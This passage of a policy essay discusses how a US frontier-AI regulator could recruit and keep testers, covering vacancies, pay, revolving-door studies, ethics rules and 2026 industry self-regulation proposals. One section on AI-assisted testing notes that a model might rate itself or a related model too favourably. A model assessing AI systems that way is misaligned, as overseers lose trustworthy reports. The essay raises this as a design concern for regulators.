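An agency may perform better with a poor head than with none. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) compares the ratings of 125 agencies with how long their Senate-confirmed posts had been empty. The ratings came from a 2020 survey of federal executives who worked with the agencies. A two-year vacancy was associated with a rating about a third of a standard deviation lower. For posts empty since President Trump first took office, the gap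 was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about which agencies performed well, and the result held without the agencies on which they disagreed.

When an agency's top post is empty, an acting head usually fills it. This person is often a capable career official, but everyone expects them to leave soon. Richardson and colleagues give the example of the Office of Personnel Management, which processed federal retirement claims by hand in an old limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Automating the work would have taken years and required help from hundreds of other agencies. An acting director with perhaps six months in the job had little reason to start, and staff had little reason to help with a plan the next director might drop.

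The damage was greatest early in a vacancy and then faded, perhaps because staff began treating the acting head as permanent. The researchers suggest that career officials might be a better choice for posts that are always empty. An earlier study by Piper and Lewis (2022) found a larger gap, about one standard deviation, for agencies with vacancies of three to four years. Presidents may be slow to fill posts at agencies they neglect in other ways, so neither study shows that the vacancies caused all the difference.

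Long vacancies are common. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent academic research confirms detrimental effects of leadership vacancies* reports that 30% or more of leadership posts in cabinet departments lack a confirmed appointee at any given time. CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation, but the same mechanism plausibly applies there. An acting director who also runs all of NIST can hardly spend three years building a team of biologists, or promise recruits that the center will still want them.

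### The case for political appointees

Defenders of political appointments argue that career officials can become slow and resistant to change, and that voters need a way to change what an agency does. They also expect appointments to bring in energetic, talented outsiders whom civil-service pay and rules would otherwise deter. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued during George W. Bush's presidency that appointees do a vital job that most career executives would not enjoy. Lewis's own data give this view some support. Programmes whose chiefs had worked in Congress or the White House scored about 13 to 14 points higher for clear purpose and sound design, although they scored no higher overall.

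A patronage system can also put experts in charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes how an expert called Uhler came to run the Steamboat Inspection Service without seeking the job or having a politician's backing, while politicians were filling the Post Office with thousands of loyalists. They apparently took it for granted that an expert should oversee steamboat boilers. A president who believes that frontier models are dangerous might also choose an expert over a loyalist, but one such appointment is weak evidence that others would follow.

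Gailmard and Patty's model provides a better argument for appointees. If expert staff favour their own policy views, someone who answers to voters has to be able to overrule them. Staff at an AI regulator might lean towards blocking too many AI models or, if most of them hope to build such models themselves, too few.

A statute could let a political appointee decide what level of risk is acceptable and put a career chief scientist, serving a fixed term of, say, six years, in charge of the tests. This would keep an experienced manager close to the technical work, and the appointee could still change policy after an election. Current practice seems to be moving the other way. Piper argues in *Expertise replaced* that science and health agencies now have fewer leaders with the right expertise and more with the right politics.

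### Pay and special hiring powers

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, the government's standard pay scale, which is capped a little below $200,000. An engineer who left an AI developer for an ordinary federal job could therefore give up four-fifths of their income.

Federal law offers several ways round the usual rules, but they solve different problems.

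| Power | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Excepted service | An agency can hire for certain jobs without the normal competitive procedure | It speeds up hiring but does not by itself raise pay |
| Critical-pay authority | The government's personnel office can approve salaries up to a cabinet secretary's, about $250,000, for especially important posts | No more than 800 posts across the government, and higher pay needs the president's approval |
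| Separate pay scales | Bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission set their own salaries, which can exceed the General Schedule's ceiling | They aim to match one another's pay, not the pay at the companies they regulate |
| Secondments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Universities, states and some non-profits can lend staff for two years, with a possible two-year extension, and can keep paying them | For-profit companies cannot take part |
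| Special government employees | Experts can work for up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job | Conflict-of-interest rules still apply, and part-time staff cannot run a team |

A separate pay scale would be the most useful of these for a permanent regulator. Congress gave one to the bank regulators in 1989 and to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002, partly because the agencies kept losing lawyers and examiners. It could do the same for an AI regulator with one sentence of legislation. But a salary of $300,000 would be less than a third of Thomas's figure.

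Thomas concludes that Congress will never let civil servants earn $1 million, and treats this as a reason to give the work to an industry-funded private body. Congress has come close once, with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company that sets pay by comparison with private utilities. Its chief executive has earned several million dollars a year. But the authority funds itself by selling electricity, which makes such salaries easier to defend than they would be at an agency funded by taxes or compulsory fees.

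Few of the regulator's staff would need to earn that much. Lawyers, inspectors, security specialists and biologists are paid less than engineers who can train frontier models. If a regulator needed 20 such engineers at $1 million each and 180 other staff at $250,000 each, salaries would total $65 million a year. Political opposition to paying 20 officials more than the president may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

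Secondments from developers would provide the same skills more cheaply. Thomas proposes them for the committees that would draft an industry body's rules. Seconded engineers would know the latest models but would expect to return to their employers, so a regulator could more safely use them to build testing tools than to judge test results.

Job security and a clear career path might attract people whom money would not. Nguyen and colleagues want testing models to become a profession rather than a step towards a job at a developer. They recommend stable careers and scholarships that students repay by working for the government, as the intelligence agencies already offer. This would take years to produce senior testers, but graduates who start their careers in government have fewer personal ties to the companies.

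Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, suggests that governments can offer staff the chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. That fits Gailmard and Patty's account, in which discretion can replace part of a salary. It also means a weak regulator will find it harder to recruit, because a tester who can only advise a developer gets less in return for a pay cut than one whose finding can delay a release.

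### Testing bodies in the United States, Britain and Europe

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models but does not regulate developers. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and advertised posts at up to about £145,000 a year, much of which came from a special allowance on top of civil-service pay. That maximum is roughly the same as the General Schedule's ceiling and far below what a developer might offer, so low pay limits alone cannot explain why the American center is weak. The center's budget is much smaller than the institute's and has stayed at $10 million for three years, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. That would pay for ten of Thomas's engineers, or fifty people at $200,000, leaving nothing for computers.

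CAISI fills some of the gap with outside help. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join as federal employees or guest researchers. According to NIST notices, the center has also worked jointly with the British institute, and in late 2026 it was still seeking comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. Sharing tests with an ally saves scarce staff time, but an American regulator could not rely on British testers to justify an order to an American company.

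The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers that neither testing body has. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, policy officials and administrators as well as technical specialists. Many of the specialists have temporary contracts, which usually end within six years. These contracts make it easier to replace people as the technology changes, but they also give staff less reason to learn European procedure in detail, since few other employers would value that knowledge.

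### Using AI instead of staff

AI tools can already write test programs, run thousands of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and search a developer's records for signs of trouble. A regulator with few testers should use them. But officials still have to decide what to test, whether a result reflects a real danger, and what to order the company to do.

AI tools can increase a tester's output only so far if a person still has to make some of the decisions. Suppose those decisions take 30% of a tester's week and AI tools could do everything else instantly. The tester could then handle about 3.3 times as many models (1 ÷ 0.3). The regulator could raise this number further only by letting the tools make some of the decisions. Developers would also use the same tools to build more models and write longer safety reports, which would give the tester more to check.

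The most capable AI tools come from the companies the regulator oversees. A developer could withdraw access during a dispute, or change a model so that this month's test results no longer matched last month's. If the regulator used the tool on the developer's own computers, the company might also learn what inspectors were looking for. A model might also rate itself, or another model from the same company, too favorably. This could happen without anyone intending it, because models with similar training can miss the same problems.

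Using tools from several developers would help only if their mistakes differed. Suppose the records contain 100 dangerous exchanges and one tool misses 20 of them. A second tool that also misses 20%, but for unrelated reasons, would find about 16 of those 20. A second tool trained on much the same data might find hardly any. Staff could measure this overlap by secretly adding known examples to the records and recording which ones each tool caught.

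The regulator could also run models with publicly available weights on its own secure computers. These would be less capable than the developers' best models, but no company could switch them off or see how inspectors used them. A statute could also require each developer to supply a fixed copy of its best model for the regulator to run itself. The regulator would then need security staff to guard those copies against theft and a large computing budget to run them.

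Heavy use of AI tools could also leave the regulator short of senior testers later. People learn to recognise misleading test results by running many tests themselves, which is the work a busy manager would automate first. A regulator that wants its own experts in ten years will have to keep giving some of this work to junior staff, even when a tool could do it faster.

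## Rules on moving between the regulator and industry

The skills that make someone a good tester at a regulator also qualify them to work for the companies it oversees. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the Commerce Department's AI testing center, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. People also move from industry to government. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became the center's head of AI safety in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for a senior research post at the UK AI Security Institute. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, and without hires from industry neither body would have had much expertise.

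The movement of people in both directions between a regulator and the industry it oversees is called the revolving door. Governments usually respond with a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not take certain jobs or lobby their old agency.

### How a future job might affect an official

Economists have three main theories about officials who hope to work in industry. The first is that they go easy on companies that might hire them, even without making a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas officials can learn from industry custom that companies reward leniency with jobs. Laws against bribery do little about such unspoken understandings.

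The second theory is that officials are tough because toughness shows skill. The third is that they favour complicated rules so that companies will later pay for people who understand them.

| Official's aim | Behaviour in office | Whom companies hire | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please a future employer | Lenient, especially towards companies that are hiring | Officials who were helpful | Dangerous products reach the market |
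| Show skill | Hard-working and strict | Officials who were effective | Perhaps some excessive cases |
| Make their knowledge valuable | Complicated rules, strictly enforced | Officials who know the rules best | Needless costs, which newcomers can least afford |

The second and third theories are hard to tell apart, because both predict that companies will hire more officials when enforcement is strict.

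### Studies that found little leniency

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% of them had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

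In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won more in damages than their colleagues did. Their cases were about as likely as their colleagues' to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than a typical firm, was associated with 28% more damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

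The best lawyers may win more cases and also get better job offers. Even so, the lawyers who left were not the lenient ones. But enforcement was weaker on some measures among lawyers based in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Connections were probably worth most in those jobs, so the first theory may be right about them.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. An SEC lawyer could help a company more by dropping the investigation before then. deHaan and colleagues looked for signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found none. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted their findings but told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that his group had found contacts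 between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for industry when enforcement was strict, and more people also joined the regulators from industry. This fits the theory that strict or complicated regulation makes inside knowledge valuable. If regulators won industry jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left at those times. But the study compared whole agencies and states, so it cannot show whether the individuals who left had been strict, and the researchers call their own test "admittedly naïve to some extent".

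Their data also show how hard it is to keep good people. About 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. More educated staff left sooner.

Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) examines hiring by American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. A firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced that it had hired a former regulator, possibly because investors expected the hire to win the firm favours. The firm also became safer. In the next quarter, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level, and its debt fell relative to its size. This did not happen when firms hired executives with no regulatory experience. Shive and Forster found scant evidence of lower fines or less enforcement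 in the two years before or after the hire, though they could see only public enforcement.

The best support for the third theory comes from *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), which traced the careers of people who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Those who worked in industry before leading an agency and again afterwards enforced the law more strictly than other heads, and oversaw more rules and more complicated ones. They may have wanted complexity, or presidents may have chosen people with industry experience for agencies whose work was already complicated.

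### Studies that found leniency

The strongest evidence for the first theory comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many of the examiners who decide patent applications later join the law firms that file them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. They found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. An examiner who would normally have granted 60 of a firm's 100 applications would instead have granted about 68 to 71 if that firm later hired them.

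Applications reach examiners more or less at random within each technical field, so the examiners could not simply have picked good applications from firms they liked. An examiner might still favour a firm for innocent reasons, such as respect for its work, and then choose to join it. Three other results make this less likely:

- Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They probably wanted to work in that area and did not know which firm would have a vacancy.
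- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed in government were not.
- The favouritism was greatest in years when firms were hiring.

It also seems to have made decisions worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

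Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied federal staff who were still in their jobs. Officials whose basic salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their old agency on anyone's behalf for a year after leaving. Using about 22 million yearly payroll records, they found unusually many people just below the threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff at these agencies who could avoid the restriction by giving up pay did so, forgoing about $6,400 on average.

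The SEC is a useful check because its staff were exempt from the restriction until 2014. SEC salaries began to cluster below the line only after the exemption ended. The researchers also compared SEC enforcement lawyers whose salaries were within $5,000 of the line. Before 2014, those above and below it brought similar numbers of cases. Afterwards, those above it brought more cases than those below, and they now had less to gain from leaving.

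Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the restriction made lawyers tougher. But the share of these lawyers below the line rose from 64% to 94%, and the few who remained above it may never have planned to leave. If so, the rule revealed who wanted a job in industry without changing how anyone worked. Under either explanation, lawyers who protected their outside prospects brought fewer cases.

The 33 agencies were also more independent than others and were more likely to write rules without White House review and bring their own lawsuits. Companies have more reason to hire people from an agency that can make its own decisions, so the independence that limits politicians' influence over an AI regulator may also make its staff more attractive to developers.

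### Why the studies disagree

These studies cover very different jobs, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the effects vary between agencies. An SEC trial lawyer works in public against a skilled opponent, and a weak performance is embarrassing. A patent examiner works alone on technical files, and hardly anyone would notice one undeserved patent among thousands. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but according to Tabakovic and Wollmann this is mostly a formality.

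The type of later employer also matters. An SEC lawyer who leaves usually joins a law firm, which loses little when the SEC wins a large penalty from its client and may even get more work from frightened companies. The firm wants to hire someone who knows how the SEC wins. ProMarket reports that former SEC lawyers do not join the leading firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, although those firms do similar and very profitable work. A patent examiner's future employer, by contrast, gains directly from each patent the examiner grants it.

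Testing frontier models looks more like examining patents in both respects. Much of the work would be secret and technical, and outsiders could rarely tell a lenient judgement from a reasonable one. Staff who left would most likely work for the developers, and a strict decision could cost one of those companies billions of dollars.

But developers also employ people to find flaws in their own models, and they would value a tester who had found a serious flaw that everyone else missed. Testers can build that reputation only if other people learn what they found. The regulator could give testers more reason to be tough by publishing test results with their names, after removing anything dangerous. The Commerce Department's center has instead stopped publishing its evaluations.

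Complicated rules are a risk in AI too. If the regulator required 300 documents, a developer might pay well for someone who knew which ones it read. The regulator could make such knowledge less valuable by publishing its procedures and explaining its decisions, though it would have to keep some test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

### What US law restricts

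Present federal law mainly limits what former officials may say to the government. With narrow exceptions for bank examiners and officials who award contracts, it does not stop them from taking a job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws* (2012). The main provisions are in the criminal conflict-of-interest statute:

| Who | Restriction | How long |
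|---|---|---|
| Any former employee | May not represent others before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally | Permanent |
| Any former employee | The same, for matters under their official responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior officials, mostly defined by salary | May not contact their old agency for anyone else on any matter on which that person wants official action | One year |
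| Senior officials | May not represent or advise foreign governments and parties | One year |

Breaking these rules can lead to up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is deliberate. Former officials may still advise a company behind the scenes, help its other employees prepare for a meeting with their former agency, or talk to members of Congress about that agency's work.

An engineer could therefore leave an AI regulator, immediately join a developer and help it get its next model through the regulator's tests, as long as someone else attended the meetings with the regulator. Other laws forbid the engineer to reveal classified information or another company's trade secrets. But the engineer may have spent months studying a rival's unreleased model and would still know what it could do. Developers might become less willing to show their models to the regulator if its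 testers often joined their competitors. This is a reason for a cooling-off period even if officials never treat developers leniently.

Models change every few months, and it is also unclear whether successive versions count as the same "matter". The permanent restriction on a tester who evaluated one version might not cover the next. A statute could settle this by treating all versions of a model family as one matter for a fixed time.

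Officials must also withdraw from matters that affect a developer while they are discussing a job with it, because the law treats the interests of a company with which an official is negotiating as the official's own. At an agency with 20 engineers overseeing six developers, some tests could be understaffed if a few engineers were considering several job offers.

Presidents have added to these rules by executive order, but the additions have not lasted. In 2017 President Trump required political appointees to promise not to lobby their old agencies for five years, then released them from the promise on his last day in office, according to the Associated Press's *Trump frees former aides from ethics pledge, lobbying ban* (2021). President Biden's order lengthened the cooling-off period for appointees. It also imposed a one-year ban on "shadow lobbying", in which former officials advise lobbyists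 instead of contacting the government themselves, according to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025). Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in a notice published in the Federal Register (2025).

President Trump had not replaced the pledge by February 2026, PolitiFact (2026) found, although he had promised during his campaign to stop officials from joining companies they regulated. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics had listed no guidance on a new pledge by 30 November. Both pledges covered political appointees, not the career staff who would test models. Congress would have to write any lasting restriction into an AI regulator's statute.

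### Recruits who own company shares

Developers pay much of their staff's income in shares, which makes recruits from industry harder to employ than former lawyers or bankers. Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Regulations exempt diversified investment funds and small holdings in listed companies, usually up to $15,000, but an engineer who has spent several years at a leading developer may own shares worth millions.

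A recruit who owns shares in their old employer would have a conflict of interest even if they stayed out of decisions about that company. For example, if a recruit with $2 million of shares voted to delay a rival's model, and the delay raised the value of those shares by 1%, the recruit would gain $20,000. A rule on how to test all frontier models would also affect the shares. In an industry with six developers, an official with a large holding in one of them could do very little of the regulator's work without a conflict of interest.

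So the recruit has to sell, but the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets officials postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest the money in government bonds or diversified funds. Not every recruit can find a buyer, because unlisted companies often limit when and to whom their staff may sell. In August 2025 the ethics office issued advice on certificates for private sales and sales by instalment, which could help.

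Shares that the recruit has not yet earned are a separate difficulty. An engineer who was promised $4 million of a developer's shares over four years and leaves after two would normally lose $2 million. If the developer let the engineer go on earning shares while working for the regulator, a regulated company would be paying a member of the regulator's staff. If it handed over the shares early as a parting gift, ethics rules would generally bar the engineer from matters involving the company for two years, rather than the usual one year for a former employer.

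Agencies can waive the conflict-of-interest rule when they consider the official's holding too small to matter. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, received waivers in 2025 that let him work on policy while keeping some technology investments. The ethics office announced in 2024 that it planned to publish a list of people who receive such waivers.

Some states have been stricter with the commissioners who regulate their electricity companies. One state law, included in a collection filed with the Missouri Public Service Commission, requires commissioners and staff who come to own shares in a regulated company to sell them within a reasonable time or lose their jobs. Congress could apply the same rule to shares in frontier developers and their main suppliers. To make the rule workable, Congress could also require developers to let employees sell their shares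 before they join the regulator.

### What cooling-off laws have done

States adopted general revolving-door laws in different years, which made it possible to compare electricity regulation before and after. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) found that a new law lowered industrial electricity prices by 5% to 9% in its first four years, but the effect then disappeared. The law made no clear difference to prices for households or shops. If utilities had been gaining leniency by offering regulators jobs, the laws seem to have interrupted this only briefly. Law and Long suggest that utilities found other ways to influence commissioners, or that regulators eventually had to let utilities pass on rising costs.

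The laws also changed who served. Among 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, those barred by law from working on their old cases had served about 3.2 years less than the others, compared with an average of 6.6 years. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to take a job in the private sector. Law and Long's earlier study, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise. The samples are small, and the states may have differed in other ways, but having less expertise would be a serious problem for an AI regulator.

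The form of the restriction may explain the shorter terms. If commissioners cannot work on their old cases after leaving office, every case they decide reduces their future opportunities, which gives them a reason to leave early. A one-year ban doesn't give them this reason because it restricts them equally after two years of service or ten.

### What a ban would cost an AI engineer

Suppose the regulator pays an engineer $250,000 a year and a frontier developer would pay $1 million. The engineer plans to stay at the regulator for three years. If the law bars the engineer from working for any frontier developer in the year after leaving, and the best other job pays $300,000, the ban costs the engineer $700,000, or about $233,000 for each year at the regulator.

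To the engineer, this is almost the same as working for the regulator for $17,000 a year with no ban. Spending three years in government already means giving up $2.25 million, and the ban raises that to $2.95 million. Many people would accept the smaller loss but not the larger one.

Yet the ban would hardly weaken the engineer's motive to please a developer, and a company can wait a year for someone it wants. If the engineer expects to work in industry for ten years after leaving, the move is worth $7.5 million more than ten further years in government. The ban reduces this gain by about 9%, to $6.8 million.

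Kalmenovitz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the present restriction on senior officials. In their model, extending it from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Removing it would raise leniency by 1.7% and the supply of recruits by 0.2%. They attribute these small effects to officials' ability to avoid the restriction by keeping their pay just below the threshold. A ban on taking industry jobs that covered officials at every salary would probably deter more recruits, as the engineer's example suggests.

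### Narrower restrictions

Congress could limit the ban to developers that the official personally supervised. The law already treats senior bank examiners this way. For a year after leaving, they may not work for any bank that they had continuing responsibility for examining during at least two months of their final year. The rule covers the companies an examiner could have favoured most and lets the examiner work elsewhere in the industry. In the table, whose figures are all invented, the engineer has supervised two of six developers and could earn $900,000 at one of the others.

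| Rule for the first year after leaving | Engineer's income that year | Cost to the engineer | Cost per year of a three-year stint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with the old agency | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No job at a developer the engineer supervised | $900,000 | $100,000 | $33,000 |
| No job at any frontier developer | $300,000 | $700,000 | $233,000 |
| No job at any frontier developer, with continued government pay | $550,000 | $450,000 | $150,000 |

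The narrower ban works only if staff specialise. If the regulator keeps its inspectors independent by rotating them among all six developers, each inspector will soon have supervised the whole industry, and the narrow ban will become a broad one. It would help to count only the developers an inspector supervised in their last year of service, as the bank rule does.

A longer ban of this kind would do more to discourage favours. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated. Bank examiners would still have plenty of choice because there are thousands of banks, but an engineer who had tested models from all six frontier developers would have to leave the field for good.

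Continued pay is worth considering for departing staff who have seen several developers' secrets. It should come on top of earnings from other permitted work, such as teaching. An engineer who had to stay idle on $250,000 would be worse off than under an unpaid ban that allowed a $300,000 job elsewhere. If a team of 20 engineers each stayed three years, about seven would leave each year, and paying them all would cost roughly $1.7 million a year. That is a small share of a $200 million budget, though critics would object to the regulator paying people who no longer work for it.

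Limits on lobbying hardly affect engineers, but they restrict former political leaders a good deal more. When Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, the committee that reviewed ex-ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government until two years after he had left office. Such a limit stops former leaders from using their contacts, but it doesn't address the risk that a tester at the regulator will be lenient with a company in order to get a job there.

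Disclosure rules are less burdensome still. The SEC makes former staff file a notice if they represent a client before it within two years of leaving. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that the Project on Government Oversight counted 789 notices from former staff over five years, some within days of their departure. Publicity alone evidently did not stop people from moving, but an AI regulator could collect more useful information by recording each former tester's new employer and comparing how the tester had judged that company's models with how colleagues judged them. This is roughly how Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism among patent examiners.

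Such checks might achieve more than a longer ban. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to predict that doubling lenient officials' chance of being caught and reprimanded would reduce leniency by 50% and the supply of recruits by 4.1%. Some of the lost recruits would presumably be people who had hoped to profit from leniency. To detect leniency, a second team could repeat a random sample of tests without knowing the first team's conclusions.

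Whichever restriction Congress chooses should apply to particular jobs, not to salaries above a certain level. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found that congressional staff kept their pay just below the level that triggered a one-year lobbying ban. At an AI regulator with its own pay scale, a salary threshold could also cover a junior engineer who had never made a decision about a company and miss a lower-paid official who had.

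The case for a full ban on taking industry jobs is strongest for the agency's leaders. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, found the evidence about ordinary SEC staff inconclusive and argued that researchers had neglected the risk from the SEC's leaders. A leader can drop an investigation or weaken a rule for every developer, and there are only a few leaders to compensate or replace. The prestige of the post may also persuade good candidates to accept a two-year ban that they would refuse for a job running tests.

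## Industry-run regulators and auditors paid by developers

Several proposals from 2026 would give much of the oversight of frontier developers to an organisation that the industry funds and helps to run, partly because private bodies are exempt from federal pay scales and most federal ethics laws. Other proposals rely on auditors whom each developer hires. Such arrangements have applied to stockbrokers, electricity companies, nuclear plants and bond issuers for decades, with very uneven results.

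### How a supervised industry regulator works

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for an industry under a government supervisor. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 firms that trade securities for customers. Nearly all such firms have to join. They pay FINRA's costs, let its examiners inspect their records and obey its rules, most of which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend its staff or expel it. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

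Membership in a self-regulatory organization (SRO) has to be compulsory, because a firm could otherwise escape a strict rule by resigning. Congress could achieve much the same effect for frontier AI by barring developers from selling models that had not passed an SRO's tests.

The SEC oversees SROs, and Congress has given similar roles to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission for futures trading, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for the electricity grid, and the Federal Trade Commission for horse racing. Congress could therefore choose a supervisor other than the SEC for AI, even though Fortune (2026) described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them.

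### The proposals of 2026

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Every company that has developed a frontier model would be a member. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise the organization. Google lists the American Medical Association as a precedent, an odd choice because doctors don't have to join it and state boards decide who may practise medicine.

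Until the FARO agreed on safety standards, each developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report was final, and the FARO would receive the report in confidence. Each of these protections has a sensible purpose, such as guarding trade secrets, but together they would let a developer write the standard, choose the auditor, and answer the criticism before any regulator saw it.

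Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of tests before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Most board members would be independent, and Hassabis hoped to recruit winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The industry would supply most of the computing power and technical talent, SiliconANGLE reported. If the tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Congress would probably have to write an exemption.

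Three days later Bloomberg reported on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's proposal for a regulator under the SEC. The plan would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards, according to the report, which Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It was still unclear who would fund the regulator, what tests it would use and what the SEC would do. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's version. Their praise does not make it a bad plan, because the government had just restricted two companies' models with little explanation, and almost any predictable procedure would have looked better to them.

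Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for AI, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Six companies signed the voluntary accord two weeks later, but Trump still opposed federal legislation, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

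Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company in the accord has now agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. So the part of the 2026 proposals closest to happening is audits by auditors the developers hire, with no regulator supervising them.

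### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic also published plans in June, and both gave the main role to a government body. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would strengthen the Commerce Department's testing center and eventually require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model. Under that rule, a developer in a hurry would have little reason to want the center to be well funded, although OpenAI does call for more funding.

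Anthropic (2026) wants developers to answer to an agency with authority to act on test results. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares this with the Federal Aviation Administration and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the agency to be able to block a release from the first day.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main overseer | Industry-funded body under a federal agency | Commerce's testing center | Government agency |
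| Power to block a release | Checks safety practices before release, but the paper gives no procedure for blocking | No | Yes |
| Outside auditor | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer, plus technical assessors certified by the center | Hired by the developer, subject to a rating and assignment system |
| Auditor's findings | Confidential report to the FARO | Technical findings go to the center | Evaluator publishes a review |
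| State AI laws | Federal government should lead | Federal law should override state laws on frontier safety | States keep their laws unless the federal law is at least as strong |

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's assignment system is meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient auditor. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* is the source for the position on state law, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is the source for the published review.

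All three companies have an interest in the outcome. Google's plan would give developers a say in their own rules, and OpenAI's would let them make the final decision on release. Anthropic's would restrain developers most but would also be the hardest for a newcomer to afford.

### Thomas's design

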